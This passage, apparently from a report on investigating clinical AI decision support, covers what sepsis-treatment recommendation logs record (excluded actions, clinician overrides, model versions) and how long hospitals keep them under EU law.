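| Every excluded action, with its estimated value, number of patients and reason for exclusion | Whether a better treatment was missing, and which rule removed it |
| The pick and the dose given, including any treatment outside the set | Whether the clinician followed, adapted or overrode the list |
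| The clinician's reason | Whether the choice rested on bedside findings, the patient's wishes or the software |
| Local settings and who changed them | Whether the hospital had altered the margin or enforced the set |

Excluded actions are the easiest to forget in an investigation because nobody saw them. In the sepsis model with 25 dose combinations, a list of three leaves out 22. The log might show that 14 of these had too few records, seven fell below the margin and one broke a hazard rule. If the patient needed one of the 14, the investigator should ask why the developer offered a list at all with so little evidence. The investigator should check for errors in the estimates if the patient needed one of the seven. The log cannot contain treatments that the designers never defined as actions, such as a small fluid dose followed by an ultrasound scan, so the investigator also needs the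 design documents.

The model version has to be an exact copy because retraining on the same records may not reproduce the list. Gottesman and colleagues found that repeating the clustering can change most of the recommendations.

If clinicians must give a reason only when they choose a treatment outside the list, overriding takes more work than accepting, and tired clinicians will accept more often. The hospital could instead ask for a reason in a random sample of all decisions, with a short menu of answers. The sample would miss the reason in many individual cases, so clinicians should also be able to add a note whenever they want.

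The hospital must also keep its records long enough to cover later lawsuits. The AI Act requires developers and hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, up to ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the only proof that the system never showed the doctor the treatment a patient needed.
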